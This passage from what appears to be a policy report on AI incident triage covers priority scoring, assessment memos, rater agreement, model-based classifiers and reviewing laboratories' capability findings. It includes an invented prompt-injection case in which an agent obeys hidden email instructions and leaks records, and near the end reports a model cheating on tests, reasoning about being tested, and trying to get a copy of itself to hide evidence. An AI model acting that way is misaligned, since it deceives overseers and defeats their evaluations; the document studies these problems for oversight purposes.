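| D | 5 | 96 | 4.57 |
| E | 5 | 70 | 4.26 |

A team that reads the highest-scoring report first will choose report A, which scores 5.99 and uses up all the team's capacity. To maximise the total score, the team would instead read the other four reports, whose scores add up to 18.3.

The logarithm causes most of this difference. Cebrian and colleagues included it so that extreme cases wouldn't dominate the scores. It has no effect when reviewers read from the top of the list, because taking logarithms never changes which of two numbers is larger, but it matters a great deal when they add scores together. Without it, report A counts for 400 and the four reports that take less effort to review count for 391 in total, which is nearly a tie.

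The simulated team almost certainly read the highest-scoring reports first. A typical expert report takes 20 units to review and a typical user report 4.5, but because the score uses a logarithm, the expert report scores less than twice as high. A team that maximised its total score would therefore fill its month with reports that take few units, and the mean would fall below the 8.60 units per report when reports are read in arrival order. The published mean instead rose to 11.18.

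An authority that copied the equation would get very different results. It would read most reports from ordinary users and hardly any from experts, so the experts would be the ones to lose interest.

Neither rule is right for every case. Four reviews of modest faults may prevent as much harm as one review of a severe fault, and they are less likely to all prove useless. But if the two options score nearly the same and report A concerns irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen, that is a good reason to read A. An authority that wants to compare sets of reports should add up a × d itself and ignore small differences, since a and d are both guesses.

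### How far to trust the simulation

The priority policy predictably finds more damaging reports, because the simulation calculates the score from the true damage before anyone has read the report. Real reviewers have to guess how serious a report is from a form or a summary.

A guess at which reports are severe can still be useful. Suppose that ten of 100 reports are severe and the team can read 50. If it reads them in arrival order, it will find five of the severe ones on average, and with perfect scores it would find all ten. Now suppose that staff mark 25 reports as urgent, and seven of those are severe. The team reads those 25 first and then 25 of the other 75, where it can expect to find one more severe report. This would bring the expected total to eight, three more than in arrival order, but would leave two severe reports unread because they had low scores.

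Scoring reports also takes time, which the simulation leaves out. If a quick look took one unit per report, it would use 42 of the team's 180 units each month, leaving time for about 12 full reviews by priority. By the earlier calculation, those would still cover about 1.8 times as much damage as reading in arrival order, so ranking seems worth the time unless the guesses are very poor.

The finding that reviewers should favour experts is weaker, because the simulation assumes that experts report more damaging risks. With the damage scales in the text, an average expert report is at least ten times as damaging as an average user report. The paper's supplement gives scales of 150 for crowdsourcing and 250 for experts, instead of the text's 200 and 500, which would halve the gap between experts and users. Nobody has measured the real gap. In the wiki case, four outside researchers provided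 the evidence, and it isn't obvious whether an intake clerk would have classed them as experts or ordinary users.

The means are also unstable, because experts' damage has such a long-tailed distribution that a few extreme reports can shift the average a lot, even over 100 runs. The share of severe reports that each policy left unread would be more informative.

In the simulation, every report is true and arrives independently of the others. In practice, a false report of a catastrophe would go to the top of the list. After the Grok update, many complaints would have arrived at once, and a ranking that works in a normal month might fail in a month like that.

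Cebrian and colleagues checked their results on several real datasets. The main one was WildChat, a collection of more than a million user conversations with ChatGPT, over 150,000 of them labelled toxic. They used toxicity scores as a stand-in for harm. These scores are a poor measure of harm because they mainly pick up offensive language. A polite request for help with a nerve agent may score lower than a crude joke.

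The check shows that the policies also select different conversations from one another when the scores come from real conversations. It doesn't show that the selected conversations were the dangerous ones. It also can't test the feedback loop, because the people in WildChat had not reported anything.

### Keeping low-ranked reports in view

An authority can rank its reports and still protect the ones at the bottom, for example by reserving some review time for each source. If the simulated team kept 20 percent of its time for ordinary users, it could review about seven of their 25 reports each month. The same time would cover one or two expert reports. Within each reserved share, staff would still read the highest-scoring reports first, and they could give any unused time to other sources.

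Cebrian and colleagues did not test this. Their diversity policy spreads attention across kinds of risk, which helps ordinary users only to the extent that they report different risks than experts do. Reserving time by source deals with the feedback loop more directly, because every group can see that someone reads its reports. But staff have to sort reporters into groups, and people will learn which group has the shortest queue. Reviewers will also spend reserved time on weak reports if a source has little to say.

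Reading a random sample of low-ranked reports is the best way to find out whether the scores are wrong. Suppose 1,000 low-ranked reports are unread at the end of a year, and staff read 100 chosen at random. If they find no severe cases, there could still be nearly 30 among the 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If they read 300 and found none, that upper limit would fall to about eight.

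A sample of this size will miss most of the severe reports that staff have misjudged, since each has only a one in ten chance of selection. But it shows roughly how many there are and what they have in common. If several are in the same language or from the same kind of reporter, staff can correct how they score such reports. They can also sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where mistakes are probably more common, as long as they allow for this when they estimate the total. Another advantage of random selection is that reporters can't predict it.

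Time limits meant to keep reports from going unread can defeat the purpose of ranking. If an office receives 42 reports a month, can review only 21, and must fully review each one within 90 days, 42 reports will fall due each month from the fourth month on. Staff would soon work only on overdue reports, oldest first, so the office would again be reading reports in order of arrival and would still miss its deadlines.

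A deadline for the first look is more realistic. NASA's analysts read every aviation report for immediate hazards before they study its causes, and users of the EU's whistleblower tool should learn within fourteen working days whether the AI Office can take their case. If each first look took one unit, the simulated team could finish them all within the month.

Staff could also raise a report's score as it waits. Adding 0.69 a month has almost the same effect as doubling a × d, so after three months a report with an a × d of 50 would have about the same score as a new one with 400. A smaller increase would protect urgent cases better but leave old reports waiting longer.

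Some events should move a report up the queue, however long it has waited. For example, the report on the unreleased model that broke into a simulated water utility may rank low while only the laboratory's staff can use the model, because accessibility is close to zero. On the day of release, millions of people may be able to use it. Reviewers should therefore recalculate the report's score when the laboratory announces a release date, so that they have time to read the report before the release.

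None of these measures creates more reviewers, so an overloaded office will have to close some reports after only a quick look. *The paradox of perfect supervision*, a World Commerce Review column on financial regulation, explains that supervisors can examine only a small fraction of what banks disclose. After a crisis, the signals they missed can look obvious, and people may blame the supervisors because they had the information. An AI authority will face the same accusation when a disaster matches a report in its files. It will have a better answer if the reviewer recorded the score, the date and the reason for closing the case.

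## Standard assessment memos and whether reviewers agree

An assessment memo should contain enough for another reviewer to check the judgement or disagree with it. If it records little more than a score and a date, colleagues have to guess how the reviewer arrived at the score. The form that a company or complainant fills in gives only the reporter's account of what happened, which the reviewer must assess in the memo.

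### What reporters provide

Agarwal and Nene (2025) write in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that most jurisdictions lack standard categories and systematic procedures for AI incident reporting. They distinguish a standard, which sets a requirement, from an assessment procedure, which explains how to check that someone has met it. If an authority adopts a reporting form but no assessment memo, companies know what to send, but the authority's staff have no instructions for judging it.

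Sidhu and colleagues compared the questions for reporters that the European Commission, the OECD and CSET have published, then wrote their own template.

| Source | The AI system | The cause | The harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Product identifiers and software versions | What went wrong and the likely cause | Mainly harm to users |
| OECD | How people were using it, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Harm to a wide range of groups, such as children, businesses and trade unions |
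| CSET | Detailed technical documents | Detailed categories from the start | Severity, including how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Model and version, intended and actual use, known safeguards | Suspected factors, both technical and organisational | Numbers of users and non-users affected, economic damage |

Sidhu and colleagues attribute the variation to a lack of consensus about what incident reports are for. The Commission's questions are enough to identify a product that deserves investigation, but an engineer trying to explain the failure would need something closer to CSET's.

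Their own template makes a reviewer's work easier in two ways. Reporters mark each date and number as known, estimated or unknown, so a guess isn't mistaken for a fact when someone copies it into a file. They also describe what the system did in one box and the suspected causes in another. This matters because a reporter who writes that "a user tricked the chatbot" has already assigned blame.

Even careful wording leaves gaps. The template defines an incident's end date as the day the system returned to normal. If a chatbot leaks medical records and the company fixes the chatbot the same day, that day is the end date, even though criminals may use the records for years. The reviewer therefore has to check separately whether the harm is continuing.

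AI agents require further questions because they act through other software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that investigators use to trace accidents in aviation and other industries back through a chain of causes. For agents, the chain includes system factors, such as flawed training data or faults in the software that connects the model to its tools, and contextual factors, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools or misleading information. The last link is a cognitive error, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a bad decision or carries out an action wrongly.

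Suppose an agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the software's failure to filter it is a system factor. The distinction helps because different people can act on each factor. The developer can improve the filter, and the company using the agent can block the page. But the categories overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever one suggests a remedy. Two reviewers who agree on every fact could therefore choose different categories.

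To find out which factors contributed to an incident, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Public databases seldom contain the most useful material, such as the reasoning the agent wrote out before it acted. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep such records and provide them on request. A memo should therefore list everything the reviewer requested and note what was not provided.

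### A memo for an invented incident

An authority can derive most of a memo's fields from these sources. Suppose a pharmacy chain answers customers' emails with an AI agent that can look up prescriptions and send attachments. On 6 March the company reports that the agent has sent customers' records to an outsider, and a customer complains separately. The next day, a reviewer writes this memo.

| Field | Entry |
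|---|---|
| Case | Number 417, first version, 7 March. Covers the company's initial report and one customer's complaint. |
| Claim | On 3 March the agent obeyed hidden instructions in an email and sent 212 customers' prescription records to an outside address. |
| Evidence checked | The company's mail log shows a message with 212 records leaving at 14:10. An email that arrived two minutes earlier contains the hidden instructions. |
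| Evidence not checked | The company says this happened only once, but it sent logs for a single day. A customer says that a stranger who phoned her on 5 March knew what medicine she takes. Her name is among the 212. |
| Still missing | Logs since 1 February, the agent's written reasoning, and a list of its tools. |
| Harm | An outsider has the health records of 212 people, and nobody can undo that. The agent is still running. The company has blocked the outside address, but another email could supply a new one. |
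| Possible causes | System: the software did not screen incoming emails for instructions. Context: the agent could read every customer's record and write to any address. Cognitive error: the agent mistook text in an email for an order from the company. |
| Judgement | In scope, credible and urgent, because the same thing could happen again today. |
| Confidence | High that the records left the company. Medium on the cause. Low that it happened only once. |
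| What would change the judgement | The case becomes less urgent if the company shows that the agent can no longer open customer records. |
| Next step | Today, the reviewer asks the company to cut off that access and alerts the data protection authority. The company has until 9 March to send the missing material. The reviewer also asks the model's developer whether other customers have received similar emails. |
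| Second reviewer | Read the evidence separately and also judged the case urgent, but has low confidence in the cause because nobody has seen the agent's reasoning. |

The reviewer rates her confidence in each claim separately. A single rating of "medium" would hide that the leak is almost certain and that only the company's word supports the claim that it happened once. If a second leak is discovered a year later, anyone who opens the file can see that nobody had verified that claim.

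A memo like this could take hours, and most reports aren't worth that much time. A short note is probably enough when a reviewer closes a report after a quick look.

### Scores and decision trees

The memo calls the case urgent, but another reviewer might use that word differently. Software security has two well-known ways of making such judgements more uniform. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns the answers to eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas. Half of the questions determine how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw:

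Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV is a weight for where the attacker has to be, AC for how difficult the attack is, PR for the privileges the attacker needs, and UI for whether a user has to do something, such as click a link. Three more questions are about the impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. The last question, "scope", is whether an attack can affect resources beyond the reach of the component that contains the flaw. If it can't, the score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up and capped at 10. If it can, a different formula applies to the impact and the total is multiplied by 1.08.

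Suppose anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw without an account if the victim clicks a link, and doing so gives the attacker complete control. The standard weights are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.62, so exploitability is about 2.8. Impact is about 5.9, and the flaw scores 8.8, which counts as "high". If the evaluator changes just one of the eight answers, to say that the scope has changed, the same flaw scores 9.6, which counts as "critical".

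Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree rather than a numerical score. The analyst answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, how much control an attacker would gain and how essential services would be affected. Each answer leads to the next branch, and the last branch ends in an action. Software makers and the organisations that run the software use different trees because they make different decisions. O'Brien and colleagues' "Track", "Attend" and "Act" levels for AI findings follow SSVC's approach.

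In the pharmacy case, a reviewer with a decision tree might ask whether the harm could recur soon and whether anyone can undo it. She would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, which would lead to "Act". With a numerical score, she would also need a way to weigh 212 leaked records against, for example, one wrong dose of insulin. She doesn't have to make that comparison with the tree because its designers have already decided which combinations of answers require action. People can inspect and criticise those decisions.

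However, a tree with four outcomes can't rank the cases that share an outcome. If 60 cases end in "Act" and the team can handle only 20, the team still needs a priority score or some other way to choose among them. The tree's questions can also be vague. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that SSVC relies on qualitative judgements, which organisations may interpret differently.

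Hellsten and colleagues summarise a study in which Koscinski and colleagues applied four systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft had patched. The systems were CVSS, SSVC, Microsoft's own index and a model that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 under all four systems. CVSS, SSVC and Microsoft's index put too many flaws in their high-priority categories. The predictive model flagged very few and missed many that attackers later exploited. Only about a fifth of those exploited flaws had ever received a score above 0.5.

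Koscinski and colleagues concluded that the systems measure different things. A devastating flaw may still attract no attackers. Similarly, if one authority ranked AI reports by the worst possible outcome and another by the likelihood of harm this month, they could put the same reports in nearly opposite orders without either making a mistake. A shared review team therefore has to agree on what to measure before it chooses a scale.

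### The same flaw, scored twice

People also disagree when they use the same system. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. Respondents split about 60 to 40 on the scope question for every flaw the researchers examined. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. In the example above, the answer to the scope question determines whether the flaw is rated high or critical.

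The participants used CVSS version 3.1, which clarified the definition of scope to make scores more consistent, but their scores were evidently still inconsistent.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws they had scored before, mixed with two unfamiliar ones. Of them, 68 percent gave at least one flaw a different severity level than before. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, so people were not simply becoming stricter or more lenient. Differences in training or employer cannot explain the changes, because each person was disagreeing with their own earlier rating.

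The results probably exaggerate the problem. Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had called contentious, and participants had only a short description of each flaw. Someone who scores a flaw in their own company's software knows far more about it.

One participant admitted to choosing an answer just to get the low score that seemed right, so the score looked calculated but reflected a personal opinion. A colleague who saw only the score couldn't have noticed this, but a memo that gives a reason for each answer would make it harder to hide. Another participant liked the questions in CVSS but disliked the scoring, which is a good reason to keep the answers in the file along with the score.

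### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two reviewers separately read the same 100 reports and mark each one as urgent or not urgent.

| | Second reviewer: urgent | Second reviewer: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: urgent | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer: not urgent | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 reports, which sounds impressive. But most reports aren't urgent, so two people who marked reports at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first reviewer calls 20 percent of the reports urgent and the second 15 percent. If they did so at random, both would say "urgent" for 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percent of reports and "not urgent" for 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 percent. They would therefore agree on 71 percent by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining 29 percentage points that they actually achieve:

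κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often describe values between about 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial, so 0.48 is mediocre. The table shows why, since at least one reviewer called 25 reports urgent but the reviewers agreed on only ten of those.

Kappa can also mislead because it depends heavily on how common urgent reports are. Suppose the reviewers again agree on 85 reports, with both calling one urgent and 84 not urgent, while the first alone calls eight urgent and the second alone calls seven urgent. Kappa falls to about 0.04. Readers can't recover these counts from kappa, so an authority should publish the whole table, which also lets them calculate kappa themselves.

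Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. If one reviewer rates severity as 5 on a five-point scale, a colleague's 4 counts as just as far off as a 1. Other measures take distance into account, which can change the result a lot. For one flaw in the study by Wunder and colleagues, about 60 percent of participants gave one answer and nearly 30 percent gave the neighbouring one, and the researchers' measure showed moderate agreement. For another flaw, participants split 70 to 30 between answers further apart on the scale, and the same measure showed poor agreement.

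No measure of agreement can show that the reviewers are right, because two people with the same blind spot will agree perfectly.

### How far human reviewers agree

The published agreement figures for AI incidents look much better than those for CVSS. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer at Meta sorted 20 incidents into six classes of failure, using only the class definitions and a description of each incident. The engineer's choices matched the author's in all 20 cases, for a kappa of 1.00. But with so few cases, two people who agree only 86 percent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of matching on every one. One of the two raters also wrote the paper, and the sample was selected to cover all the classes that occur in real incidents, so it didn't resemble an ordinary week's reports.

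*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a more careful procedure for classifying 156 failures in services that run AI models. Two raters first labelled about a fifth of the incidents using a draft rulebook, then discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. A second round of labels for 31 of the incidents matched the original ones about 90 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. Because this second round was so small, the 95 percent confidence interval for kappa extends down to 0.75.

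In both studies, raters classified what had gone wrong, often from a description that named the cause. A first reviewer has the harder task of judging urgency from an incomplete account. The studies show how well people can agree when they have clear categories and good information, and an authority shouldn't expect as much agreement from its first reviews.

Conference reviewing may be a better guide to decisions of that kind, because reviewers have to weigh several qualities and can accept only some of the submissions. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested its process in 2014 by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They agreed on 74 percent of all the papers, but kappa was only about 0.33.

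NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23 percent of them. Again, each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Each committee had several reviewers per paper, so adding people doesn't make borderline decisions repeatable. The committees agreed much more readily on which papers were weak than on which good ones to accept.

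Reviewers at an overloaded AI authority may likewise agree that most reports can wait, but disagree about which of the rest to read first. The analogy isn't exact, because conference reviewers judge originality and importance, while a question like "is the agent still running?" has a factual answer. A memo or decision tree built on such factual questions should produce more agreement than a general question about importance.

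### Training, examples and double review

There is little direct evidence that training makes reviewers agree more. Wunder and colleagues found no effect of attending an official CVSS course, but only about a dozen participants had taken the course for each version, so the study could easily have missed an effect. They also found no effect of years of experience, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues had linked experience to accuracy.

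People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, and those who could correctly answer questions about difficult cases in the documents were more accurate still. This could mean that the documents help, or that careful people are more likely to read them. Together, the personal characteristics explained only about 12 percent of the variation in accuracy, so an authority would probably gain more by rewriting a bad question than by looking for better reviewers.

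CVSS already has calibration cases, which are worked examples with agreed answers. The official collection explains the scores of 29 flaws. But the guidance is spread over three documents. About 30 percent of the participants had never read any of them, while 77 percent used the online calculator. Wunder and colleagues suggest putting the guidance in the calculator. An AI authority could likewise put a short example beside each field of its memo. The example next to "harm" might explain that a leak of medical records counts as irreversible even after the company fixes the software.

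The rulebook in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* shows how to find out which examples reviewers need. Staff separately label the same batch of real reports, compare their labels and rewrite the rules wherever they disagreed. The paper gives no kappa for the draft rulebook, so we can't tell how much the revision helped. An authority that tried this should measure agreement before and after the revision, using new reports the second time because reviewers may remember the answers they discussed.

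Double review reveals disagreement but doesn't settle it. In the example with 100 reports, the authority could treat a report as urgent if either reviewer says so, which gives 25 urgent reports, or only if both do, which gives ten. The first rule makes more sense at the first review, because treating a report as urgent unnecessarily wastes a few hours, while missing an emergency could do far more harm. The reviewers can then discuss the 15 reports they disagreed on.

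The second reviewer should write down a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's. This takes longer than having a lead reviewer write the assessment and others comment on it, but it avoids the temptation to go along with a plausible draft. Many offices can't review everything twice and might give a second reading only to reports the first reviewer marked urgent. In the example, that would remove some of the first reviewer's false alarms but miss the five reports that only the second reviewer thought urgent. A few second readings therefore have to go to reports that the first reviewer set aside.

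### Language models as first readers

A language model can read every report within minutes. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that has classified all the reports in the AI Incident Database. Volunteers had never applied any single set of categories to all of them. The results are on the AI Incident Tracker, a public website that is now part of MIT's AI Risk Repository.

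The tool uses the model Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first step, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns the incident to categories of risk. In the second, it rates the severity of ten types of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. It receives only the list of harms in this step, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The model also gives a short reason for each decision, and the tool indicates whether the reports contained enough information for a reliable classification.

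Hiding the original text keeps a newspaper article's indignant tone from inflating the severity rating, and human reviewers might benefit from a similar separation. But the second step then can't take into account a harm that the first step overlooked. A person who checks the stored reasons can often see where the mistake began.

Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20 percent of incidents. A few ratings were much further off, in some cases because the original reports were thin or inconsistent. Differences were more common for harms that depend on interpretation than for those that can be counted. Mylius calls the tool a proof of concept and the trends in its results illustrative. The 20 percent figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often two people would differ by as much on the same incidents.

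*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) compares a language model's judgments with a human benchmark. The model read news about 286 incidents and judged which of 171 work tasks involved AI in each. Two researchers separately marked whether they agreed with the model's answers, then settled on a joint verdict. The model's kappa against that verdict was 0.76, which is respectable but lower than the benchmark the researchers set from their own annotations. The real gap may be larger, because the researchers were reviewing the model's answers, and people tend to accept suggestions that look reasonable.

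In another check, Mengesha and colleagues compared a panel of people with the language model they use to track trends. When deciding which incidents matched two precisely worded questions, the model differed from the people no more than the people differed from one another. Mengesha and colleagues call this a sanity check because they had too few comparisons to prove anything.

Performance also depends on the kind of report. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models voted on how to classify 6,639 incidents, using a list of 20 risks and an "out of scope" option. Of these incidents, 6,297 were security notices written by engineers. The other 342 were summaries of news stories about harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the paper treats their labels as less reliable. Complaints from the public will look more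 like the news stories, so a tool that performs well on technical notices could do worse on these complaints, which arrive in the largest numbers.

### When urgent reports are rare

Suppose an authority receives 1,000 reports, of which ten are urgent. A language model catches 90 percent of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
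| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The model flags nine of the ten urgent reports and raises about 50 false alarms. Only about one flag in six is correct, even though the error rates sound low, because there are 99 times as many ordinary reports as urgent ones. The model classifies about 95 percent of all reports correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 99 percent. An authority should therefore ask a supplier what share of urgent reports and what share of ordinary reports the model flags, and ignore overall accuracy.

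The model is still useful for deciding what to read first. Staff could read 59 reports instead of 1,000 and find nine of the ten urgent ones. Letting the model close the other 941 reports would be much riskier, because one of them is urgent and a small random sample would probably miss it.

More of the model's flags would be correct if urgent reports were more common. If 100 of the 1,000 reports were urgent, the same model would correctly flag 90 and raise 45 false alarms, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Developers often test a classifier on a collection with many examples of each category, where most of its flags will be correct. The authority needs to test it on a typical month of its own reports, which experienced reviewers have labelled without seeing the model's answers.

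A reviewer who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may also read the next flag less carefully. Raising the model's threshold would reduce the number of flags but would probably miss some urgent reports. In the example, 50 unnecessary readings might be worth it to avoid missing a second emergency, but an authority with 100,000 reports would have about 5,000 false alarms to read.

Having several models vote would reduce errors only so far, because their mistakes won't be independent. Models that have learned from much the same text are likely to misread the same reports, and wording that a dishonest reporter designed to fool one model may fool them all. If the mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three models with the same error rates would catch 97 percent of urgent reports and raise only about seven false alarms per 1,000.

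## Judging capability findings that a laboratory submits about its own model

Review teams receive far fewer capability findings from laboratories than complaints from the public, but each finding is much harder to check. The laboratory chose the tests, holds the raw results and knows the model better than anyone outside. In the water-utility example, the reviewer knows that the model got in on six of twenty attempts only because the laboratory wrote that on a form. If its staff also tried a harder network and left out the results, the reviewer could not tell from the form.

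Reviewers can compare a laboratory's confidential submission with its published reports, but this helps only a little because the same company wrote both. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report before they release a new or substantially modified model. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026), the report must cover the model's capabilities, intended uses and limitations, and the results of risk assessments.

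### What was claimed, and about which version

A submission usually contains a result, an interpretation of the result and a rating. The reviewer should record these separately because each needs different evidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute separated its result from its interpretation when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. It drew no broader conclusion because the simulation had no active defenders and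 no penalty for setting off alarms, so a memo that shortened the finding to "can take over company networks" would be wrong.

Reviewers should examine failures with the same care. Mythos did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation that includes operational technology, the systems that run industrial machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. In the water-utility case, the reviewer should ask where each of the fourteen failed attempts ended.

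The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos, which the institute received later, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Both versions had the same product name, so a memo that recorded only the name would soon have misled anyone who relied on it. The memo has to identify the exact version, and the laboratory should tell the reviewer when it replaces that version.

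The reviewer also needs to know which safeguards were on during testing. OpenAI says that its published cyber results for GPT-6 Astra come from a special access programme for defenders, and that the default product is more restricted. Results without safeguards indicate what someone who stole the model could do, while results with them are a better guide to what an ordinary customer could do.

### How hard the testers tried

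A model's results depend partly on how long it may work. Testers set this limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit. For a set of shorter hacking tasks, the institute allowed only 2.5 million.

The lower limit can hide what a model can do. Under it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest tasks every time. It solved the sixth every time only after the testers removed the limit. A laboratory that submitted only the first results could truthfully report that its model did not reliably solve the sixth task.

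The low limit is reasonable because it lets the institute compare models over several years. Without a limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a trend. But a reviewer who wants to know how dangerous a model is needs results at the largest budget a determined attacker could use. The laboratory should therefore send results for several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the reported rate is probably too low.

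Test results also depend on the software that testers connect to a model so it can run commands and keep track of its work. The institute says its own simple version understates what models can do with better software. Weak elicitation matters most when the laboratory reports that a model failed.

### How many attempts there were

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed over thousands. If it succeeds in 3 of 10, a 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. At the lower end, three or more successes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the upper end, three or fewer would be just as rare.

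| Test | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, earlier Mythos version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones, later Mythos version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Simulated water utility (invented) | 6 of 20 | 12–54% |
| The same test with no successes (invented) | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |

The intervals for the two Mythos versions overlap between 26 and 65 percent. This overlap doesn't prove that the versions are equally good, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If they were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37 percent of the time. The institute would have needed about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30 and 60 percent.

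The later version completed Cooling Tower and the earlier one did not, which is further evidence that the later version is better. The number of steps completed could also help, because a pass rate counts an attempt that ends at step 31 as a failure, the same as one that ends at step 2. In the institute's first tests, Mythos averaged 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Reviewers should ask for the number of steps reached in every attempt.

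For triage, it may not matter which version is better. An attacker can try more than once. At a 30 percent success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, and even at a 7 percent rate, they would give a chance of about 30 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since a failed one might alert the defenders, but either version's result would justify a prompt review.

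### What counted as success

The scoring rules can matter more than the number of attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

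METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same software. Its capability estimate for the model therefore depended on how it scored these attempts.

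| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

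A reviewer assessing whether the model can do software work without cheating should probably start with the 11.3-hour figure. It may still be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success would overstate the model's ability, since real projects seldom contain a hidden answer to steal. A model that breaks into the scoring system has also shown that it has some hacking skill and will sometimes ignore instructions, so the reviewer should pass those attempts to whoever assesses cyberattacks and loss of control.

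METR published all three figures. A laboratory that followed METR's standard method could have sent only the first, and the reviewer would have seen an unremarkable result. A submission should therefore include the number of cheating attempts and the result under each way of scoring them. It should also include the exact instructions given to the model, because METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

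METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, the highest in OpenAI's safety rules. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion seems reasonable, but even an outside evaluator with access to the model had to depend partly on the laboratory's own figures.

### Whether the model recognised the test

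METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test might perform below its ability or follow rules that it would break elsewhere, so its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence that it will behave well in use.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

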